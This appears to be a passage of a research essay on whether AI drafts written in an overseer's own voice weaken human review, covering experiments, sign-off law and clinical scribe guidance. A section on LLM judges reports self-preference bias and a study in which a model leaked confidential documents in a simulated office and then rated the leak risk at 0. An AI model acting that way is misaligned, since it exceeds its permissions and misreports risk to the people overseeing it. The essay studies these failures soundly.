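Qin and colleagues counted every addition, deletion and change as an edit, so the difference in edits doesn't by itself show that people checked less. People who let the AI write more of the essay had less to type, and would have made fewer edits even if they had examined each suggestion closely. The share of accepted AI words that people later revised did not differ reliably between the groups.

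People may also have had good reasons to accept more. Those with the personalized version spent longer on the articles (about nine and a half minutes instead of six and a half) and highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. Their suggestions were based on passages they had already read and chosen. Qin and colleagues, however, think people were no longer highlighting to understand the articles, only to supply the AI with material.

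The result is still useful here because acceptance rose while felt authorship fell, whereas both rose in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. So people can accept more of a text without feeling that it is theirs, and they might approve a tool's drafts just because the drafts match what they expect to read.

Personalizing a draft's content could be riskier for sign-off than personalizing its voice. A medical tool that learned which advice a physician usually gives would produce drafts that the physician tends to agree with. If that advice were wrong for a particular patient, the physician would have little reason to notice, even if the draft sounded nothing like them.

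### Whether people trust what resembles them

A familiar voice could also raise acceptance by making people trust the tool more. People seem to like machines that resemble them, just as they like other things that do. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the researchers' own summary of their work, describes three experiments in which people exchanged short written messages with versions of GPT-4. Anxious people felt more connected to a version that wrote anxiously, and extroverts to one that wrote like an extrovert. In the third experiment, people felt closer to a version that mirrored their whole personality profile than to one with the opposite profile, and wrote to it in more positive language. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

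These experiments in effect measured how much people liked a chatbot, and people can like a chatbot without believing it. Research on speech comes closer to measuring belief. The marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun, in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), discusses a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* that found people more persuaded by voices similar to their own. Part of the study compared the voices of investors and entrepreneurs on the television programme *Shark Tank*. The similarity was in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch, which has no obvious equivalent in an email.

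Hyun mentions two limits. Similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear, and a voice too close to the listener's own might start to seem creepy. If the first limit also applies to writing, similarity would matter most when a physician signs off without opening the patient's chart. The chart is much better evidence than style, and without it the physician has only the message to go on.

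In a study that measured whether people relied on a model, they didn't rely on it more when it wrote like them. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question they could use a model's answer or work it out themselves. The model's suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other.

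Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the model that used standard English. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it overall. For users of Queer slang, neither reliance (p = 0.09) nor trust differed significantly between the two models, although the paper's abstract implies that reliance did. They felt more strongly that the slang-using model was a social presence, as one would expect from the personality experiments, but this didn't make them rely on it more.

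The participants' comments suggest why the imitation failed. Some people enjoyed it, and one said the answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it forced, thought it mocked the group it was imitating, or didn't want software to talk that way at all. Basoah and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate stock phrases into each style, so participants got a model's imitation of how people like them talk. A tool trained on one person's sent mail would probably imitate that person better.

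Imitating an individual can also backfire. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept a fixed, friendly style. For the others, software analysed the small grammatical words in their last five messages before each reply and generated instructions for adjusting the chatbot's style. People found the adjusting chatbot less personal and less satisfying. They even rated it as less adaptive than the fixed-style chatbot (3.7 versus 4.1 out of 5). The difference in trust just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

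The manipulation was weak. Averaged over the conversation, the adjusting chatbot's style was not significantly closer to the user's than the fixed style was. Its similarity to the user's style held steady, while the fixed-style chatbot's declined. Brandt and Wang suspect that people noticed the style shifting from one reply to the next and found the chatbot incoherent. A drafting tool with a stable profile of its user's style wouldn't have this problem, but one that kept revising the profile might.

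There is also a lack of evidence that trust in a person transfers to a machine that sounds like them. In *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) had 65 followers of two online content creators rate the creator they knew better. The followers then rated a virtual character that spoke with a clone of that creator's voice or with a stranger's. Many recognized the creator's voice, but hearing it didn't reliably bring their ratings of the character's trustworthiness, competence or likability closer to their ratings of the creator. Only the extraversion ratings moved closer. The character's stiff face may have interfered with any effect, and 65 people are too few to detect a small one.

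On balance, people seem to feel closer to a machine that resembles them, at least when the imitation is good and consistent. The evidence that they also rely on it more is poor, and some of it suggests they rely on it less.

However, none of these machines was writing on anyone's behalf. A chatbot that uses people's own dialect can seem presumptuous because they expect it to have its own voice, but a draft that will go out under the physician's name is supposed to sound like the physician. The reasons people gave for disliking the imitations therefore may not apply to drafts. The feelings of closeness may not apply either, since a physician reading a draft isn't in a conversation with anyone.

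### Acceptance is not checking

The best guess is that matching a writer's voice raises acceptance a little, at least for some people. But acceptance, like the edit rate, is almost no evidence of how carefully people check a draft, so even a firm finding that it rises would not show that they check less.

Suppose 5% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error, about the share physicians found in the University of California, Davis trial of an AI scribe. An overseer who used to correct all of those errors, and now corrects none, will approve only 5 percentage points more drafts unchanged. Another who checks as carefully as ever, but no longer has to fix the greetings, might approve 30 points more. Judged by acceptance, the second would seem to have become far more careless, although only the first is letting errors through.

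Most drafts are sound, so the acceptance rate mainly reflects what people do with sound drafts.

### The missing experiment

Planting errors in drafts written in two styles would test the second view. An experiment with four groups could settle more by also varying whether the overseer gets true or false information about who wrote the drafts.

| | Told correctly that an AI wrote the drafts | Told falsely that they wrote the drafts themselves |
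|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own voice | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Neutral voice | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The false information has to be believable. In a first session, the overseers (clinicians, say, or people who answer customers' letters) could write replies to 40 short messages, using a file of facts about each case. These replies would also give the model samples to imitate. A few weeks later, the overseers would review 40 AI-written replies to the same messages. The experimenters would tell Groups 2 and 4 that these were their own replies from the first session, with the wording tidied by software. Without the mention of software, Group 4 would not believe that the neutral drafts were theirs.

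The researchers would write each reply once and then produce both versions from it, so that the two made the same claims. Independent judges should confirm that the claims match and that neither version is clearer or longer. Otherwise the experiment might test good prose against bad. The researchers would also need to check that the imitation had worked, which they could do by asking the overseers afterwards how much the drafts sounded like them. Without this check, a null result would be as hard to interpret as the one for the professional writers.

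Four of the 40 drafts would be faulty. Two would contain a statement that the case file contradicts, such as "no results have come back yet" when a result is in the file. The other two would omit something the recipient needs to know, such as when to seek urgent help. Different overseers should get the errors in different messages, in case some messages make errors easier to spot. Overseers could open the case file and approve, edit or reject each draft. They would learn of the errors and the deception only at the end.

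The main result would be the catch rate (100% minus the miss rate), reported separately for false statements and omissions. The researchers could also use false alarms on the 36 sound drafts to calculate d′ and c. The software should record how often people opened the case file and how long they spent on each draft. Some people won't believe what they are told about the author. The researchers should ask who doubted it but keep everyone in the main analysis, because the people who see through a deception may also be the most careful reviewers.

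If the first view is right, Group 1 will catch fewer errors than Group 3, even though both know that an AI wrote the drafts. The second view predicts no such difference, and the third predicts that all four groups will do about equally badly. If the voice makes a difference only between Groups 2 and 4, it does harm by supporting a false belief about who wrote the drafts, and an honest label should prevent most of that harm.

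Such an experiment would have to be large. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of the planted errors, so suppose that the catch rate is 30% with a neutral voice, and that a familiar voice would lower it to 20%. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.20 and p̄ = 0.25, the two square roots are 0.612 and 0.608, and

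n = (1.200 + 0.511)² / 0.01 ≈ 293.

So each group needs about 293 independent judgments of faulty drafts. Sound drafts don't count toward this number.

If each overseer judged only one faulty draft, that would mean 293 people per group. It is cheaper to have each person judge several, but then the judgments aren't independent, because a careful person tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. The number of judgments has to rise by a factor of

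1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of faulty drafts per person, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. Nobody knows ρ for this task. The table assumes that it is 0.2.

| Faulty drafts per person | Judgments needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 4 | 469 | 118 |
| 10 | 821 | 83 |
| 20 | 1,407 | 71 |

Showing each overseer four faulty drafts instead of one greatly reduces the number of people to recruit, but adding more soon stops helping and makes the experiment less realistic. If only one draft in ten is faulty, each person would have to review 200 drafts to see 20 faulty ones. Making errors more common would shorten the task, but overseers would soon learn to expect them.

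If each person reviewed four faulty drafts, the four groups would need about 470 people in total to detect a ten-point fall, either among people who know that an AI wrote the drafts or among people who think they wrote the drafts themselves. Showing that the fall is ten points larger in one case than in the other would take about twice as many people. The physician simulation had 20 physicians and produced 80 judgments of faulty drafts. If the physicians had been split between two voices, the chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would have been less than one in five.

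Equal catch rates in a sample of this size would not prove that voice is harmless. Voice could still lower the true catch rate by up to about seven points, which could matter a good deal for a tool that drafts millions of messages.

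## Is it the style or the belief about who wrote it? Evidence from models that review text

Nobody appears to have run the four-group experiment on people, but researchers have run parts of it on language models, which now grade other models' answers and check code before anyone uses it. The two possible causes of leniency are easier to separate in a model. Researchers can show it the same text twice and change only what the prompt implies about the author, or hide the author and see whether the model still favors text like its own.

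The difference matters for sign-off because an honest label might correct a false belief about the author, but it can't make a draft's style less familiar. (A model's "belief" here means only what the prompt, or the text itself, indicates about the author.)

### Predictable text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. It can appear even when nobody tells the model which text is its own, so researchers looked for a cause in the text. The main candidate was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a given model to predict.

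A language model gives each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) a probability based on the words before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives the three words of "No results yet" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If "Labs still pending" gets 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, its perplexity is 20. The two phrases mean the same thing to the patient, and both are false if a result came in this morning. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing likely words.

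Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on chatbot conversations in which people had picked the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. The researchers then examined six open models whose probabilities they could read. Five favored the more predictable answer, and four of those did so more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether one of the answers was the model's own.

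This suggested that self-preference is only a bias toward familiar text. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, and all these models are long out of date.

Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), open models from four families judged one another's answers, but no model judged its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges could also predict answers from their own family more easily, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families' answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that predictability caused that part of it.

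*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that perplexity explains little of a judge's preference, with a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

### Better answers and shared opinions

A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at.

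Even that may not be favoritism. Someone who can't solve a problem will also have trouble telling which of two solutions is right, and may pick a wrong one at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If J is the judge, o_J its own answer, o_K the other model's, and o_R the better answer that both compete against, the self-preference on a question is

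Δ = P(J votes for o_J over o_R) − P(J votes for o_K over o_R).

On a set of mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 28%. It favored other models' wrong answers slightly more, so Δ was about −2 points and the 28% is not evidence of bias toward its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54%, and Δ was 20 points, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference was no greater than the judges' preference for other models' mistakes. Roughly half of the tests lost statistical significance.

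Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found even less evidence that models prefer their own voice. The paper reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions. Models favored their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), given how popular those descriptions were with the other models and how much each model liked AI text in general. But the models shared a strong taste for AI writing. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

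The reanalysis would very probably have detected an effect of five points, but it can't rule out an effect of two or three points. It also covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste.

Żatuchin's survey of other research describes self-preference as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of about equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favored their own and nine favored the other model's. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This is some of the most direct evidence that style matters, although the rewriting may also have changed what the answers said.

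The newest experiment suggests the opposite. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, they compared the rank it got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Since all the models ranked the same answers, the answers' quality can't explain the difference. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 0.09 places.

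So hiding the author doesn't guarantee a neutral review. But I doubt that style explains the whole 1.22 places.

A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it, and will also rank other answers higher if they recommend it. Żatuchin raises the same problem with another experiment, where a model's own text was also the only text that agreed with it. Shared opinions would also fit a result in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images. On average, the models favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

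### What a label changes

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of belief about authorship separately from writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The models wrote none of the sentences, so their selections didn't contain their own writing, although a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

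The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. When they didn't know who had made a selection, they favored their own by 0.003 points, after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness. This figure excludes two judges whose scores barely varied (on every criterion, at least 81% of each judge's scores fell on two neighboring values). The selections had no style for the judges to respond to, so the result isn't evidence against an effect of style.

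Next, the researchers labeled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges rated selections labeled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this difference. Compared with no label, most judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

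The effect also appeared when the models rated research proposals that another model had rewritten in one style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility. A label can therefore change what a judge focuses on without raising every score. The stories and proposals had no planted errors, so these ratings don't show whether the label would make judges miss more mistakes.

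### Text in the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed mistakes. The researchers had models write patches (small changes to a program's code) and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Chatbot software marks each turn in a conversation as the user's or the model's. The patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, appeared as the model's own previous turn, or was written and rated by the model in a single turn. Automated tests showed which patches worked.

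The table gives the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, for patches written by GPT-5.

| Model rating the patch | Where the patch appeared | Chance of rating the working patch higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User's turn, new conversation | 99% |
| GPT-5 | Its own previous turn | 92% |
| GPT-5 | Same turn as the rating | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Presented as its own previous turn | 99% |
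| Claude Sonnet 4 | Presented as part of the same turn | 99% |

If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, GPT-5's d′ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 in the second row and 1.7 in the third. GPT-5 raised its ratings mostly for patches that failed, so it did not just become more lenient overall.

The bias was large only when the code was the model's own and the conversation also presented it that way. GPT-5 rated its own code very accurately in a new conversation, and Claude rated GPT-5's code just as accurately when it appeared in Claude's turn, so neither authorship nor position caused the problem by itself. The table's comparison uses two different judges, but the researchers found the same pattern when they tested many pairings of writer and rater models.

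The bias also affected judgments of safety. In one setting, it made models five times as likely to approve insecure code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, and the researchers tested short, simple scenarios.

Telling a model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. The averages usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. The effect Chae and colleagues found, 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, isn't much larger, so the two studies agree that a stated label has a modest effect at most. Khullar and colleagues also found that the layout of a conversation can have a much bigger effect.

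Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that position can matter even when the model didn't write the text. Tsui planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's turn or in the model's. The size of the resulting blind spot is

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's turn).

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Tsui attributes this to the example conversations used to fine-tune such models, which contain almost no corrections of errors. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had really made. When errors they had missed were moved to the user's turn, the models caught about 4% to 11% of them.

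Two other experiments found little or no bias toward a model's own work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. It found 27% in a new session and 28% in the session that had produced the text. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections to their own drafts. Each correction fixed a fault that a program could verify, such as a missing title. The models rejected 15% of the corrections, and other models rejected 20% of the same ones. The difference could be chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate bias. Models may also overlook a fault in their own work but accept a correction once someone proposes it.

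### Recognizing and claiming text

The first view requires that a reader infer who wrote a text from its style and then become lenient because of that inference. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in models.

Models could sometimes pick out their own text, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text and how it was presented. They did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. They also tended to pick whichever text seemed better as their own, so a strong model seemed good at recognizing its own text when the alternative came from a weak one. But most models still did somewhat better than chance against models of similar strength, so this tendency doesn't fully explain their accuracy.

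The researchers then found that GPT-OSS 20B ranked text higher after they trained it to identify that text as its own. After it was trained to recognize its own writing, it ranked its answers 0.76 places higher than before in a list of answers from many models. After it was trained to identify the writing of another model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

This is the best evidence from models that learning to link a style with oneself can change a judgment. But the effect was strongest when the training task most resembled the ranking task, so the model may have partly learned to pick a certain kind of text whenever it had to choose. Another of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly ranked its own text lower after learning to recognize it.

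### What carries over to people

Perplexity resembles reading fluency, since both concern how well a text fits what the reader expects. The experiments that hid who wrote the text therefore make it more plausible that a familiar style could influence a person who knows an AI wrote the draft. But people may skip words when a text is easy to read, as proofreaders seem to do, while a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each word, however predictable it is. Experiments on models are therefore a poor test of whether a familiar voice makes people skim, and they could underestimate the effect.

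A model also has no reputation at stake and no memory of composing the text beyond what the conversation contains. Its leniency toward its own turn may just reflect patterns in its training data, and can't come from wounded pride. Trouche and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had thought of their arguments minutes earlier and may have cared about being right. Concern for their reputation could make a physician defend a message, but could also make them check it more carefully to avoid an embarrassing mistake.

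The software correctly labels the 59-word message as not written by the physician. The closest condition in Khullar and colleagues' experiment is probably the one in which GPT-5 read its own code in the user's turn. It judged the code very well, which is mildly encouraging for honest labels. However, a drafting tool may put its text in the reply box, where the physician's own words normally go. If people respond like these models, that position could make the message feel like theirs despite the label. The four-group experiment could test this by showing some overseers the draft in the reply box and others the same draft in a separate panel.

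## What human sign-off can still guarantee

Sign-off lets a person catch errors, gives them the power to refuse, and makes them responsible for what they approve. The physician can correct the 59-word message or stop it, because nothing goes out without their approval. If they approve it, they are answerable for what the patient reads.

Being responsible for a message, catching its errors, and having the authority to stop it don't always go together, though people who call for "a human in the loop" tend to treat them as one thing. A physician who approves messages without reading them is still responsible for them. A nurse may spot a wrong dose and have no authority to hold the message back. A pharmacist who notices the mistake a day later has caught an error but never approved the message and couldn't have stopped it.

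### Two court orders that skipped the review

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with the help of AI. The cases show that when nobody catches errors before an order is issued, the judge who signed it is still responsible for it and can withdraw it. Nothing suggests that the AI had imitated either judge's style, so the cases are not evidence about whether a familiar voice weakens review.

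On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a lawsuit involving a teachers' federation. According to Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the statute, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order from public information. The court had then posted an early draft that hadn't been through the usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

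The other case was a securities lawsuit in New Jersey. Judge Julien Neals's court issued an opinion on June 30, and on July 22 the defendants' lawyers wrote to point out mistakes. According to Grassley's summary of their letter, the opinion contained quotations that weren't in the decisions it cited and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against the judge's policy. Here too, the court had released an early draft that hadn't been through the standard review.

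By the judges' accounts, both orders went out with a judge's authority but without review. The opposing lawyers caught the errors because they had a reason to check every line. But a patient who reads that no results have come back usually can't check whether that's true.

Sign-off did more to keep the judges responsible. Both had to explain themselves to the courts' administrative office, for the Senate to read, though only months after the orders appeared. Wingate wrote, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". Both judges have since tightened their review. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft independently, with printouts of the cited cases attached to the final version. Neals has put the ban on AI drafting and research into writing.

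### What a familiar voice could weaken

The job most exposed to a familiar voice is catching errors, since it depends on how the overseer reads.

The power to refuse is safer, because a draft's style can't remove the reject button. Style could still make people use the button less, by raising their threshold for objecting and by making refusal take longer. Suppose the physician needs 80 seconds to write a message from scratch and 50 seconds to reword a generic draft. Throwing the generic draft away adds 30 seconds, but throwing away a draft that already sounds right adds 80, so the physician will want a stronger reason to do it. That is good when the draft is sound, but a concern when the physician is only vaguely uneasy and would have started again if it took little extra time. Any draft that needs no rewording has this effect, including one in a good house style.

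Writing AI output in the overseer's voice doesn't change who is formally responsible for it. Ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that it might even make overseers feel more responsible. But it could make it harder for other people to tell what the overseer's signature means. A message in someone's personal style used to be decent evidence that they had written it, and therefore thought about what it said. It no longer is if a tool can produce the same style without them.

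People keep using a text after the overseer has signed it. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that other clinicians copy and summarise signed notes, and that billing staff and other AI systems work from them. If a note omits the patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may never learn of it. A reader who takes the note for the physician's own words will probably have less reason to doubt it.

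### What the rules require

The best-known rule on human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14*, whose current text the European Commission has put online, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

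Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a start date of December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them will be covered only if their makers later change the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A tool that drafts ordinary email probably isn't high-risk, so the rule won't cover most everyday sign-offs.

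The article protects the power to refuse much more firmly than it ensures that errors are caught. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still not check. In the experiment with 669 writers described earlier, a warning that AI may distort their text made no reliable difference to how often people edited it. Lawmakers asked for more in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

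Data protection law comes closer to regulating what the overseer actually does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that involve no meaningful human input. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That definition took effect on February 5, 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

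The British regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. Someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't count. In the ICO's example, a hiring manager uses software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each.

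Suppose the same software also wrote the rejection letters in the manager's voice. The letters would read as if the manager had considered the applications, when the manager had only seen a red mark. This wouldn't change the result of the ICO's test, which depends on what the manager did and not on how the letters sound. The ICO also doesn't count designing a scoring system as human involvement in later decisions, because the design work happens long before anyone applies. The same reasoning seems to apply if the software learned from letters the manager wrote in the past.

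The test applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it presumably doesn't cover drafts like the physician's routine message about an elbow. The detailed guidance is also unfinished. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from March. The regulator, renamed the Information Commission in September, was still promising guidance on AI and automated decisions in November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

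The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns clinicians who use AI scribes about automation bias. It tells them to review every AI-written summary for made-up content, excessive shortening and missing information, ideally as soon as the appointment ends. Clinicians remain responsible for the accuracy of the record and should label it to show that AI helped create it. The label would give later readers some of the information about who wrote the record that a familiar style can hide.

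The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's companion *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to investigate further if the AI's output contradicts their clinical intuition. This is sensible when a draft recommends an odd drug, but it doesn't help with the sentence about test results, which matches what the physician expects.

None of these provisions sets a maximum miss rate for overseers. They can establish in advance who is responsible and who may refuse, but they can only instruct people to catch errors. The health system relies heavily on that instruction. An Australian health department document quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* states that "Quality assurance relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs for accuracy".

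### Why the edit rate is a poor gauge

The edit rate is a tempting way for an organisation to check whether its overseers are following the instruction, because the software can easily record it. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) advises medical practices to track how many AI notes go out unedited, and regards it as a warning sign when a physician stops editing altogether.

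In an invented example, a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them seriously wrong. While the tool uses a generic voice, the overseers reword 600 drafts and fix 15 of the 50 wrong ones, about the share that physicians caught in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Then the tool learns to write in the overseers' own voices, and they reword only 100. They may still fix 15 of the wrong drafts, or they may become less careful and fix 8. For simplicity, no draft is both reworded and corrected.

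| | Drafts reworded | Errors fixed | Drafts edited | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voice | 600 | 15 | 615 | 35 |
| Matched voice, same care | 100 | 15 | 115 | 35 |
| Matched voice, less care | 100 | 8 | 108 | 42 |

The edit rate falls from 61.5% to about 11% whether or not the overseers have become careless. If they have, then in a batch of 1,000 drafts they edit 108 instead of 115, and seven more messages with serious errors reach their recipients. Chance alone would move the number of edited drafts by about 10 from one batch to the next. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 32,000 drafts at each level of care, and even then a slightly better imitation of people's greetings could explain the gap.

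Bala's measure has the same problem. The number of unedited drafts rises from 385 to 885 in one case and 892 in the other, so a practice tracking it would be alarmed in both cases, even though nothing had gone wrong in one of them.

The edit rate can sometimes prove that review is failing, because an overseer can't fix an error without editing or rejecting the draft. If 50 drafts in 1,000 are seriously wrong and the overseers change or reject only 20, at least 30 wrong drafts have gone out. So Bala is right to worry about a physician who never edits anything, if the tool still makes serious errors. But no edit rate can prove that review is working, because the edits might all be trivial, such as changes to greetings.

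Counting factual corrections separately would help, but a fall from 15 corrections to 8 could mean either that overseers were missing more errors or that the tool was making fewer. To tell which, someone has to know how many errors there were to find, which is a reason to plant some.

### What clinicians' edits are for

The example assumes that most edits concern wording, which seems to be wrong for clinical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), a study by a group at the University of California, Irvine, analysed notes from 200 appointments. Clinicians most often edited orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They edited terminology (11.6%) and language style (7.2%) less often, so even a perfect imitation of their style would have saved them few edits. A sharp fall in the edit rate after a style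 update would therefore be more worrying for notes like these than for messages, which people may reword more.

The same group then interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users of an AI scribe, about why they edit its notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's transplant recorded in the patient's history. Twenty-five mentioned adding details that their specialty needs, 25 meeting billing, legal or evidential standards, and 26 making notes more professional or quicker to read. These figures count clinicians, not edits. Most clinicians care about style but may not edit for it very often, so the figures don't contradict the low share of style edits in the earlier analysis.

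The interviews also show how hard it is to separate style from substance. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus". Another complained that when they said something was possible, the AI wrote it down as definite. Correcting this kind of wording changes what the note claims, and the clinician has to think about how strong the evidence is. Software that sorts edits automatically might still file these corrections under tone, since they change only a few words.

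Some of the clinicians wanted the tool to hedge by default, and one expected to make fewer corrections as a result. Notes would probably become more accurate on average. However, the word "likely" in a diagnosis would no longer show that the clinician had weighed the evidence, since the tool may have added it only because that clinician usually does. A tool that learns an overseer's voice can therefore save typing but also remove occasions for the overseer to use judgment.

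Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth distinguish two ways a drafting tool can fail clinicians. They call it unreliability when drafts need so much editing that they save no time, and irresponsibility when poor drafts go out unedited. A low edit rate suggests that the drafts are reliable, but it can also mean that clinicians are sending poor drafts without correcting them.

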